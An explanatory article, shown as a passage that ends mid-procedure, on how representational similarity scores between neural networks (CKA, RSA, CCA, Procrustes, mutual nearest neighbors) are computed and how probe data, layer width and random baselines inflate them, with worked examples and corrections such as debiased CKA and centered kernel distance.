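# How probe data, layer choice and random baselines affect similarity scores between neural networks

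## How a similarity score between two networks is computed

A representational similarity score measures how alike two neural networks are internally. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, called its activation, for each input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and apply a formula to the two records. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such formulas and distinguishes them from measures of functional similarity, which compare only the networks' outputs.

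Researchers usually compute a similarity score to find out whether separately trained networks have learned the same internal structure. Comparing units one by one does not answer this, because training starts from random weights and the order of the units is arbitrary, so the fifth unit of one network has no reason to match the fifth unit of another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted a score that could show whether networks with different starting weights learn similar representations, and whether layers in different architectures correspond. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, went much further, concluding from such scores that networks with different training data and objectives, including image networks and language networks, are converging on a shared statistical model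 of reality.

### From two networks to two tables

The researcher first picks $n$ inputs, the probe dataset, and runs both networks on all of them. The researcher also chooses one layer in each network and records the two layers' activations in representation matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. The layers may differ in width, the number of columns, but row $i$ must belong to the same input in both matrices. Huh and colleagues relaxed this rule to compare vision with language by pairing a picture's row in one network with its caption's row in the other.

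Many layers produce more than one list of numbers per input. A language model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an image network may have a grid of them. The researcher has to flatten or average these into a single row. Most measures then require centering, which means subtracting from each column its average over the probe dataset. Finally, the measure reduces $X$ and $Y$ to one number.

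### Linear CKA, with an example by hand

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, avoids matching units altogether. It compares how each layer arranges the inputs relative to one another. From the centered matrices one computes two Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each is an $n$-by-$n$ table whose entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of rows $i$ and $j$: positive if the layer places the two inputs on the same side of the average, negative if it places them on opposite sides. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

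$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the score, but stretching it in only one direction does.

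Take two networks, A and B, with two units in the chosen layer of each, and four inputs.

| Input | A | B | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| b | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| c | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| d | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The raw activations differ in every row. The centered Gram matrices nevertheless come out identical:

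$$K=L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the eight nonzero entries sum to 32, so CKA is $32/(\sqrt{32}\cdot\sqrt{32})=1$. Both layers place the inputs at the corners of a square, and a quarter turn rotates one square onto the other.

Now replace input d with another input, e. Suppose that network A produces (2, 2) for e, just as it did for d, while B produces (4, 2). $K$ stays as it was. In B the column averages move from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the centered rows of a, b and c change too, although B's activations for them did not. The four centered rows are now (0, −1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, 1), which gives

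$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&5&-5\\-1&1&-5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of products $\langle K,L\rangle$ is again 32, but the squared entries of $L$ now sum to 112, so CKA is $32/(\sqrt{32}\cdot\sqrt{112})\approx 0.53$. Neither network's weights have changed, so the score depends on the inputs as well as the two networks.

### The other common measures

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two groups. Measures in the first group, which includes canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance, fit an explicit mapping between the units of the two networks. The second group includes RSA and CKA.

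Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where nobody can say in advance which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead. In a common version, $D^X_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation between the entries above the diagonal of the two tables:

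$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^X),\mathrm{vec}(D^Y)\big)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. Other versions measure dissimilarity differently. The 2008 method uses correlation distance, so rotation can change its result.

RSA and CKA are closely related. Squared distances can be computed from the Gram matrix, since $D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that centering the tables of squared distances and comparing them by cosine gives exactly linear CKA. Without that centering, the RSA score can be positive when CKA is 0. In Williams's example with three inputs and two units, CKA is 0 and the uncentered RSA score is about 1/3, the lowest value that three points in a plane can produce.

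Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a further pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer, of width $d$, has no directions left:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i),\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i$$

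The mean $\bar\rho$ stays the same under any invertible linear map, which may stretch, shear and re-mix the units as long as it loses no information. Two variants are meant to make CCA less sensitive to noise. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first discards the directions along which the activations vary least, typically keeping 99 percent of the variance. It keeps CCA's invariance only if the linear map does not change which directions are kept. PWCCA replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, giving more weight to correlations whose directions account for more of the original activations. Because the weights depend on the individual units, even a rotation can change the PWCCA score, though uniform scaling cannot.

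Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$ of one representation onto the other:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Rotation leaves the distance unchanged. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first centers each matrix and divides it by its Frobenius norm. After this normalization, uniform scaling also leaves the distance unchanged, and the squared distance lies between 0, a perfect match, and 2.

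Mutual k-nearest neighbors (mKNN), the measure behind the convergence claim of Huh and colleagues, keeps only the identity of each input's closest companions. If $S_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in $X$, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbor score doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling, or any other transformation that preserves each input's set of nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues used it with $k=10$ neighbors and about a thousand inputs. They preferred it to CKA partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

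In the example above, all five measures give a perfect result for inputs a, b, c and d, and an imperfect result when e replaces d.

| Measure | Unchanged by | With d | With e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.53 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mean CCA correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.50 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (normalized) | rotation, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.85 |
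| mKNN, k = 2 (Euclidean distances) | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.75 |

Researchers disagree about which invariance is right. Raghu and colleagues favored invariance to all invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo such a map, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training itself is sensitive to these maps. They also argued that the relative size of different directions carries information, because networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). A measure that discards size gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

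Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, a text model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until the measured difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two copies trained from different random seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components. By then the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier reading the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With PWCCA, they had to delete only about 55%, but PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of a differently seeded copy than from any other layer of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between CKA and PWCCA on both tests.

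### Similar geometry and shared mechanism

All of these scores describe geometry, the arrangement of the probe inputs in a layer's activation space. Researchers often want to use them to draw conclusions about mechanism, meaning the steps by which a network produces those activations and what its later layers do with them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) classes CKA, RSA and SVCCA as representation-only metrics because they are computed only from activations on the shared probe set. Two networks that arrange the probe inputs in the same way therefore get a perfect score, even if they produce that arrangement by different steps or, like A and B, would diverge on an input outside the probe set.

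In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far geometry and function can vary independently in a two-layer network without nonlinearities, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Its output for input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves every output the same but multiplies the hidden representation by $Q$. CCA would still return 1 for the old and new hidden layers, whereas CKA and RSA generally would not. The hidden representation can vary so much that, for a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve it optimally while the hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant.

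The task determines the geometry only under extra constraints. Among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determine the table of similarities between inputs. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also makes representations task-specific, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not. So when two trained networks share a geometry, the cause may be that training favored small or robust weights in both, and not just that they compute the same function.

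For the same reason, a low score is weak evidence that two networks compute different functions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes part of the problem to activity irrelevant to the task, which can dominate a raw RSA comparison and make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found high scores more informative. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of high functional similarity (an accuracy ratio above 0.95), though functional similarity was often high when representational similarity was low. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' point that the same representation can support different functions. Two identical hidden layers offer the same information to any readout, but the weights that follow can still turn it into different outputs. In practice,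 scores are also rarely close enough to 1 to guarantee high functional similarity.

A score in the middle of the range is hard to interpret on its own. The mKNN score of 0.75 in the example is close to chance, because each input has only three possible neighbors, and two random picks of two out of three overlap by 0.67 on average. The CCA score of 0.50 is the lowest possible. Centering four inputs leaves three dimensions, in which the two planes that the layers span must share a line, so one correlation is always exactly 1. The number of inputs relative to the widths of the layers therefore affects the score of even unrelated networks, and debiased CKA is designed to correct for this. The score also depends on the kind of inputs, as the swap of d for e showed, and on which layers are compared, since any layer of one network can be paired with any layer of the other. The remaining choice is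 the baseline, the score that two networks with nothing learned in common would get on the same inputs.

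## How sample size and layer width raise the score of unrelated representations

Linear CKA between two representation matrices filled with independent random numbers is about 0.50 when each matrix has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units. With 4,096 units and the same number of inputs, it is about 0.80. These scores are null baselines, the values to expect when two representations are unrelated. For random numbers of this kind, they depend only on the sample size $n$ and the width $d$.

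### Where the baseline comes from

The numerator of linear CKA, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, sums one squared term for each pair of a unit in $X$ and a unit in $Y$. Each term reflects the covariance between the two units, meaning how far their activations rise and fall together over the probe dataset. Two unrelated units have a true covariance of zero, but over a finite number of inputs their measured covariance will be slightly positive or negative by chance. CKA squares these chance covariances before summing them, so they accumulate, whereas in a plain sum they would tend to cancel.

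Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the expected size of the sum. They assume that the two representations are independent and that each is isotropic, meaning that its units are uncorrelated with one another and all have variance 1. The covariance between one unit of $X$ and one unit of $Y$, estimated from $n$ inputs, then has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ such pairs, so for the table of covariances $C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$,

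$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the accidental covariance between two units is typically about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001. But two layers of width 1,024 have more than a million pairs of units, and their squared covariances add up to about 1,025.

CKA divides this by the corresponding totals for each layer compared with itself. A layer's own covariance table has $d$ variances near 1 on its diagonal, which contribute about $d$ to the sum of squares. The remaining entries are accidental covariances again, and they contribute about $d^2/n$. For two layers of equal width the ratio is therefore roughly

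$$\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

A slightly different version, which also covers unequal widths, appears in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They take it from earlier work by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{d_x+n+1}\cdot\frac{d_y}{d_y+n+1}}$$

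At equal width this becomes $d/(d+n+1)$, which gives the following baselines.

| Measure | Width | n = 1,024 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Linear CKA | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | any | 0.01 | 0.001 |

More inputs lower the baseline, but slowly. At a width of 1,024, it takes about 101,000 inputs to bring the baseline down to 0.01.

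The Gram matrices show the same effect. When a layer has many units, the rows for any two random inputs are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of a row with itself is about $d$, while the inner product of two different rows is only around $\sqrt d$ in size, with either sign. As $d$ grows and $n$ stays fixed, the diagonal of both Gram matrices becomes much larger than the other entries. Each input is then similar only to itself in both networks, so the cosine between the two matrices approaches 1.

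The mutual nearest-neighbor score also has a baseline, but it does not depend on width. If the representations are independent, the $k$ nearest neighbors of an input in $Y$ are a random choice from the other $n-1$ inputs. Each of its neighbors in $X$ is among them with probability $k/(n-1)$, which is therefore the expected score. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, that is about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues point out that a researcher can hold $k$ fixed across experiments, whereas the architecture determines the width $d$. They also found that the baseline of measures built on all pairwise distances, such as Procrustes distance, grows with width, as CKA's does.

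### Real activations are not isotropic

The CKA formula is only a guide for real networks, because trained layers concentrate their variance in some directions. Statisticians often summarize this concentration by the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component,

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio $\gamma$ equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. Repeating the calculation above with unequal variances gives a baseline of roughly $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$ for two layers with the same participation ratio. A layer with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 50 would then have a baseline of about 0.05 at 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.80 under the formula based on $d$. The formula based on $d$ therefore tends to overstate the baseline, by an amount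 that is hard to predict from the layer's width alone.

Width matters most when researchers compare networks of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues show that width also inflates scores when two representations share some structure, so a pair of wide networks can score higher than a pair of narrow ones without having more in common. Reporting the highest score among many pairs of layers raises the baseline further. Flattening a convolutional layer's grid of activations into a single row can make the representation very wide. For example, 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid make 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

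### When width reaches sample size

The problem is more severe for the CCA family. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe dataset has examples, no measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps can distinguish one representation from another.

To prove this, let $X$ and $Y$ be two representation matrices with $n$ rows, one per input, and $p\geq n$ columns. Suppose that the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others. We can extend $X$ to a square invertible matrix $X'$ by adding $p-n$ linearly independent rows perpendicular to the existing ones, and extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $X'A=Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation give $XA=Y$. Because $A$ is an invertible linear map from $X$ to $Y$, any similarity measure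 $s$ that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must satisfy $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third representation $Z$.

Layer width can inflate CCA scores even when it is well below the sample size. In the earlier example with four inputs and two units, centering forced one canonical correlation to equal 1. For the same reason, two layers of width $d$ compared on $n$ inputs have at least $2d-(n-1)$ correlations equal to 1. With $n=1{,}024$ and $d=768$, that is at least 513 of the 768 correlations, so the mean CCA correlation is at least about 0.67 even for random numbers. SVCCA avoids this only if it discards enough directions to leave far fewer than $n$.

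The theorem does not apply to CKA because an invertible linear map can change the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each layer. Each pair contributes its squared overlap, weighted by the variance of both components, and the map can change those variances. At large widths, CKA has a high baseline but can still distinguish representations that score above it, while a full CCA with $d\geq n$ returns 1 whatever the networks have learned.

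### Random matrices and brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the CKA baseline by comparing one 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA, which they call biased CKA, rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The approximation above gives biased CKA scores of about 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The score cannot go much beyond 0.71 while one matrix stays at 1,024 columns, and it approaches 1 only if both matrices widen.

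Murphy and colleagues then tested brain data, where the number of measured features often exceeds the number of stimuli. They used THINGS, a public dataset of brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. Three participants had functional MRI data for 720 images, and another three had data for 1,854 images from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The researchers gave the same images to two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, the second of which was designed to imitate stages of the mammalian visual system. They computed CKA between each network layer and the brain data in the correct order, the brain data with rows shuffled so that responses no longer matched images, and random numbers.

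Biased CKA was high even for random numbers. For the primary visual cortex (V1), correctly ordered data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly ordered functional MRI, and showed no alignment for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have concluded from biased CKA that both kinds of recording matched both networks. The lack of alignment for MEG is weaker evidence, since Murphy and colleagues tried only one way of cleaning the signal and expect less noisy data to show some alignment.

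The size of a brain region also affects comparisons between regions. V1 had 997 measurement points on average, and the left fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, had 112. By the approximation, random data with V1's dimensions should score about twice as high against any given network layer as random data with the face area's dimensions. Only debiased CKA recovered the pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual regions match early network layers and later regions match later ones.

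Shuffled recordings and random numbers got different biased CKA scores, even when Murphy and colleagues matched the random numbers to the mean and spread of each measurement point. They suggest that biased CKA also responds to a general pattern typical of brain activity. Correlations between neighboring points in the brain may be enough to explain the difference more simply. Shuffling the rows preserves these correlations, while independent random numbers have none, so the shuffled recordings would have a lower participation ratio and therefore a lower baseline.

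The same problem arises with language models. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They averaged its last-layer activations over the 128 tokens it generated and compared the result with the activations of DINOv2, an image network, for the same images. To check whether averaging alone could raise the score, they added random noise to the averaged representation 100 times, both with the correct pairing of captions and images and with a shuffled pairing. Biased CKA increased in these tests, although neither noise nor shuffling adds real correspondence. With added noise, debiased CKA fell when the pairing was correct and did not change systematically when it was shuffled.

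The participation ratio explains the effect of noise. Isotropic noise spreads a representation's variance over more directions, which raises $\gamma$ and therefore the baseline. Shuffling alone doesn't change the denominator of CKA and can only reduce the agreement in the numerator, so the noise most likely causes the rise among shuffled pairs too.

### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA removes the part of the score that comes from comparing inputs with themselves. It requires at least four inputs. Kornblith and colleagues described it in an updated version of their paper, building on earlier statistical work, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers kept publishing results with biased CKA.

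1. Compute the Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ as for ordinary CKA.
2. Set every diagonal entry of both to zero.
3. Center each table with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal. For $i\neq j$,

$$K^U_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell}K_{i\ell}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell}K_{\ell j}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{\ell,m}K_{\ell m}$$

   and $K^U_{ii}=0$. Every row and column of $K^U$ then sums to zero. Do the same for $L$.
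4. Take the cosine between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K^U,L^U\rangle}{\|K^U\|_F\,\|L^U\|_F}$$

For independent representations, the numerator has an expected value of exactly zero at any width. Individual scores vary around zero and can now be negative, down to −1. Researchers can estimate this variation by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of inputs and recomputing the score.

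The earlier example shows how much the diagonal can matter. With inputs a, b, c and e, networks A and B had a CKA of 0.53, and the numerator $\langle K,L\rangle$ was 32. The diagonal entries supplied 24 of that 32. After steps 2 and 3 the tables are

$$K^U=\frac{2}{3}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&-2\\1&0&-2&1\\1&-2&0&1\\-2&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^U=2\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1&0\\-1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&-1\\0&1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

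The products of matching entries cancel, so debiased CKA is 0. With input d instead of e, the two Gram matrices are identical and debiased CKA is still 1. Four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the zero does not prove that the networks are unrelated.

### When the units are a sample too

Debiased CKA treats the inputs as a sample from a larger set and the units as complete. Neuroscientists can rarely do that, because an electrode array picks up a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that the error then goes the other way. If a researcher samples $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons from two populations with participation ratios $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, debiased CKA comes out at approximately

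$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\right)}}$$

The cause is again self-comparison. The numerator pairs neurons from one population only with neurons from the other. The denominator uses each population's Gram matrix twice, so it also pairs every sampled neuron with itself, which inflates the denominator and lowers the score. Chun and colleagues simulated populations with 300 equally varying dimensions and a true CKA of 1. With 200 neurons sampled from each, the formula gives a debiased score of only 0.40.

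Their corrected estimator leaves out repeated neurons as well as repeated inputs. In the simulation, it recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons. The correction may also be relevant to the low debiased scores for functional MRI, which Murphy and colleagues attributed to having only 720 images.

Whether to apply this correction to artificial networks depends on what the score should describe. A researcher comparing two particular layers, with access to every unit in both, has no missing units to correct for. The correction makes sense if the researcher kept only a random subset of a very wide layer, or regards the units as draws from a larger population of possible features and wants to compare those populations.

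*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where these two views give opposite answers. Take two independent isotropic clouds of points, like the random matrices at the start of this section, and keep the probe dataset fixed while the number of units grows without limit. After scaling, both Gram matrices become the identity matrix. Each network then places every input equally far from every other, so the two geometries are the same and the CKA between them is 1. With equal numbers of inputs and units, ordinary CKA gives about 0.50. If the units are complete and the inputs are a sample, the true value is 0 and this score is about 0.50 too high. But if the units are a sample from an unlimited population, and the question is how that population arranges these particular inputs, the true value is 1 and the score is about 0.50 too low.

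Xiong and colleagues also proved that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case. Their proof uses a network A whose units all follow one pattern of responses to the inputs. In network B, a randomly chosen unit follows that pattern with probability $p$ and an unrelated pattern otherwise. The true CKA is $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$. In a sample of $N$ units from B, only the number of units that follow the first pattern gives information about $p$, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so the two cannot agree over a whole range of values of $p$. The name "debiased CKA" is therefore slightly misleading. The numerator and the two terms under the square root in the denominator are unbiased when the units are complete, but the ratio generally is not.

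### Centered kernel distance

The bias that remains in CKA comes from the division. Xiong and colleagues avoid it by subtracting instead. Write $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centered similarity functions of the two networks, averaged over the full population of units and defined for all possible inputs. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\|\bar K-\bar L\|^2=\|\bar K\|^2+\|\bar L\|^2-2\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle$$

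Leaving out repeated inputs and repeated units gives an unbiased estimate of each of the three terms, and sums of unbiased estimates are unbiased. Xiong and colleagues also bounded the estimate's variance. With $n$ inputs and $d_x$ and $d_y$ sampled units,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}{}^2\big)<C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\right),\qquad \epsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{d_x}+\frac1{d_y}$$

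The constant $C$ depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. The dimension of the input space does not affect how fast the error shrinks, so complicated inputs such as natural photographs don't necessarily need far more samples than simple ones.

The bound also shows why adding inputs alone stops helping. With 100 units from each network, going from 100 inputs to 10,000 reduces $\epsilon$ only from 0.030 to 0.020. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each network, $\epsilon$ is 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal, unless one is much easier to collect. In their tests on random networks, trained image networks and recordings from macaque visual cortex, the error in CKD shrank much as the bound predicts. The error in CKA followed no such pattern, and its dependence on the numbers of inputs and units varied widely across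 settings.

CKD depends on the scale of the activations, which CKA was designed to avoid. Doubling all the activations in one network multiplies its Gram matrix by four and changes the distance, even though the arrangement of the inputs is the same up to scale. CKD also lacks a fixed upper limit like CKA's 1, which makes values hard to compare between pairs of networks with different activation sizes. Xiong and colleagues do not propose CKD as a replacement for CKA, and they agree with Klabunde and colleagues that researchers should use several measures together.

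## Why untrained networks score as similar

Debiased CKA is close to zero for two tables of independent random numbers, but it can be close to 1 for two untrained networks that receive the same inputs, and adding more inputs does not lower that score. An untrained network's weights are random, but its activations still depend on the inputs. Random weights tend to keep similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart, so two untrained networks can arrange the inputs in similar ways.

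### A wide random layer

The simplest case is a layer without a nonlinearity. Each unit has a weight vector $w$, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its activation for input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the product $(w\cdot x)(w\cdot y)$ has expected value $x\cdot y$. The corresponding entry of the layer's Gram matrix is the sum of this product over all units, so in a wide layer, dividing the entry by the number of units gives approximately $x\cdot y$. Two wide layers with different random weights therefore both approximately reproduce the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, up to scale.

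Most networks also apply a nonlinearity. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative activations with zero. The expected product then depends on the lengths of the two inputs and on the angle $t$ between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot y)\big]=\frac{|x||y|}{2\pi}\big(\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t\big)$$

This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul introduced in 2009. To derive it, note that only the part of $w$ in the plane of $x$ and $y$ affects the two activations. Let $r$ be the length of that part and $\varphi$ its angle from $x$. Both activations are positive only if $\varphi$ lies between $t-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and outside that arc the product is zero. Inside it, the product is $|x||y|\,r^2\cos\varphi\cos(\varphi-t)$. All directions are equally likely and $r^2$ has an expected value of 2, so the expected product is

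$$\frac{2|x||y|}{2\pi}\int_{t-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\cos(\varphi-t)\,d\varphi$$

and the integral equals $\tfrac12\big(\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t\big)$. For inputs of length 1 this gives the following values.

| Angle between inputs | Inner product of the inputs | Expected product after a random ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.16 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.05 |
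| 180° | −1 | 0 |

ReLU compresses the range of similarities between inputs but keeps their order. In a layer of 1,024 units, the average product of the activations for two perpendicular inputs is 0.16, with a typical error of about 0.015. A second random layer has the same expected values but different errors. As both layers widen, their Gram matrices become nearly identical and CKA approaches 1. Debiasing makes no difference because the entries off the diagonal match as closely as those on it. Shuffling the inputs of one network would destroy this agreement but leave the inflation from width.

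How wide a layer has to be depends on the probe dataset. For two random layers of width $d$ without a nonlinearity, averaging the numerator and denominator of CKA over the random weights gives, with unlimited inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+\gamma+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the inputs themselves. Photographs tend to have a low participation ratio, because neighboring pixels vary together. With $\gamma=10$, two random layers of 64 units would score about 0.85, and two of 1,024 units about 0.99. If the inputs were color images of pure static, 32 pixels on each side, $\gamma$ would be 3,072 and the 64-unit layers would score about 0.02. The same two untrained networks can thus look almost identical on photographs and unrelated on static.

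Each added random layer applies the same function to the angles between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs of equal length are about 71° apart after one wide ReLU layer and 60° apart after two. The angles keep shrinking in deeper layers but remain a fixed function of the original angles, so two random networks of the same design still agree there if their layers are wide enough. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of a picture, preserve the similarity between corresponding patches in much the same way.

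### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found a case where this effect made two randomized networks score as more similar than two trained ones. They compared first layers of the image network ResNet-18 on 20 pictures from CIFAR-10. The trained pair was a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. To make the randomized pair, they took two copies of the ImageNet network and added different random noise, with variance 1, to every weight of each. CKA was 0.95 for the trained pair and 0.99 for the randomized pair.

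The randomized networks were not fully independent because both were made by adding noise to the same trained weights. But trained convolution weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the noise probably hid most of what the two networks had in common. The small sample is a more serious concern. Even unrelated representations with a participation ratio of 10 would score about 0.33 on 20 inputs, by the approximation $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$. The sample size therefore probably raised both scores, and the gap of 0.04 might not hold for a different 20 pictures. However, 0.33 is far below 0.99, and random pairs also scored at least as high as trained pairs when Cui and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set instead of 20 pictures from it.

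To correct for this, they treat input similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without any direct link between them. They remove its effect by regression before comparing the networks.

1. Center the raw inputs, for example the pixel values, and compute their Gram matrix $K^0$.
2. For each network, find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the network's own Gram matrix $K$. The least-squares coefficient is $\hat\alpha=\langle K^0,K\rangle/\langle K^0,K^0\rangle$.
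3. Subtract the fitted part, leaving the remainder $dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0$. Do the same for $L$, with its own coefficient.
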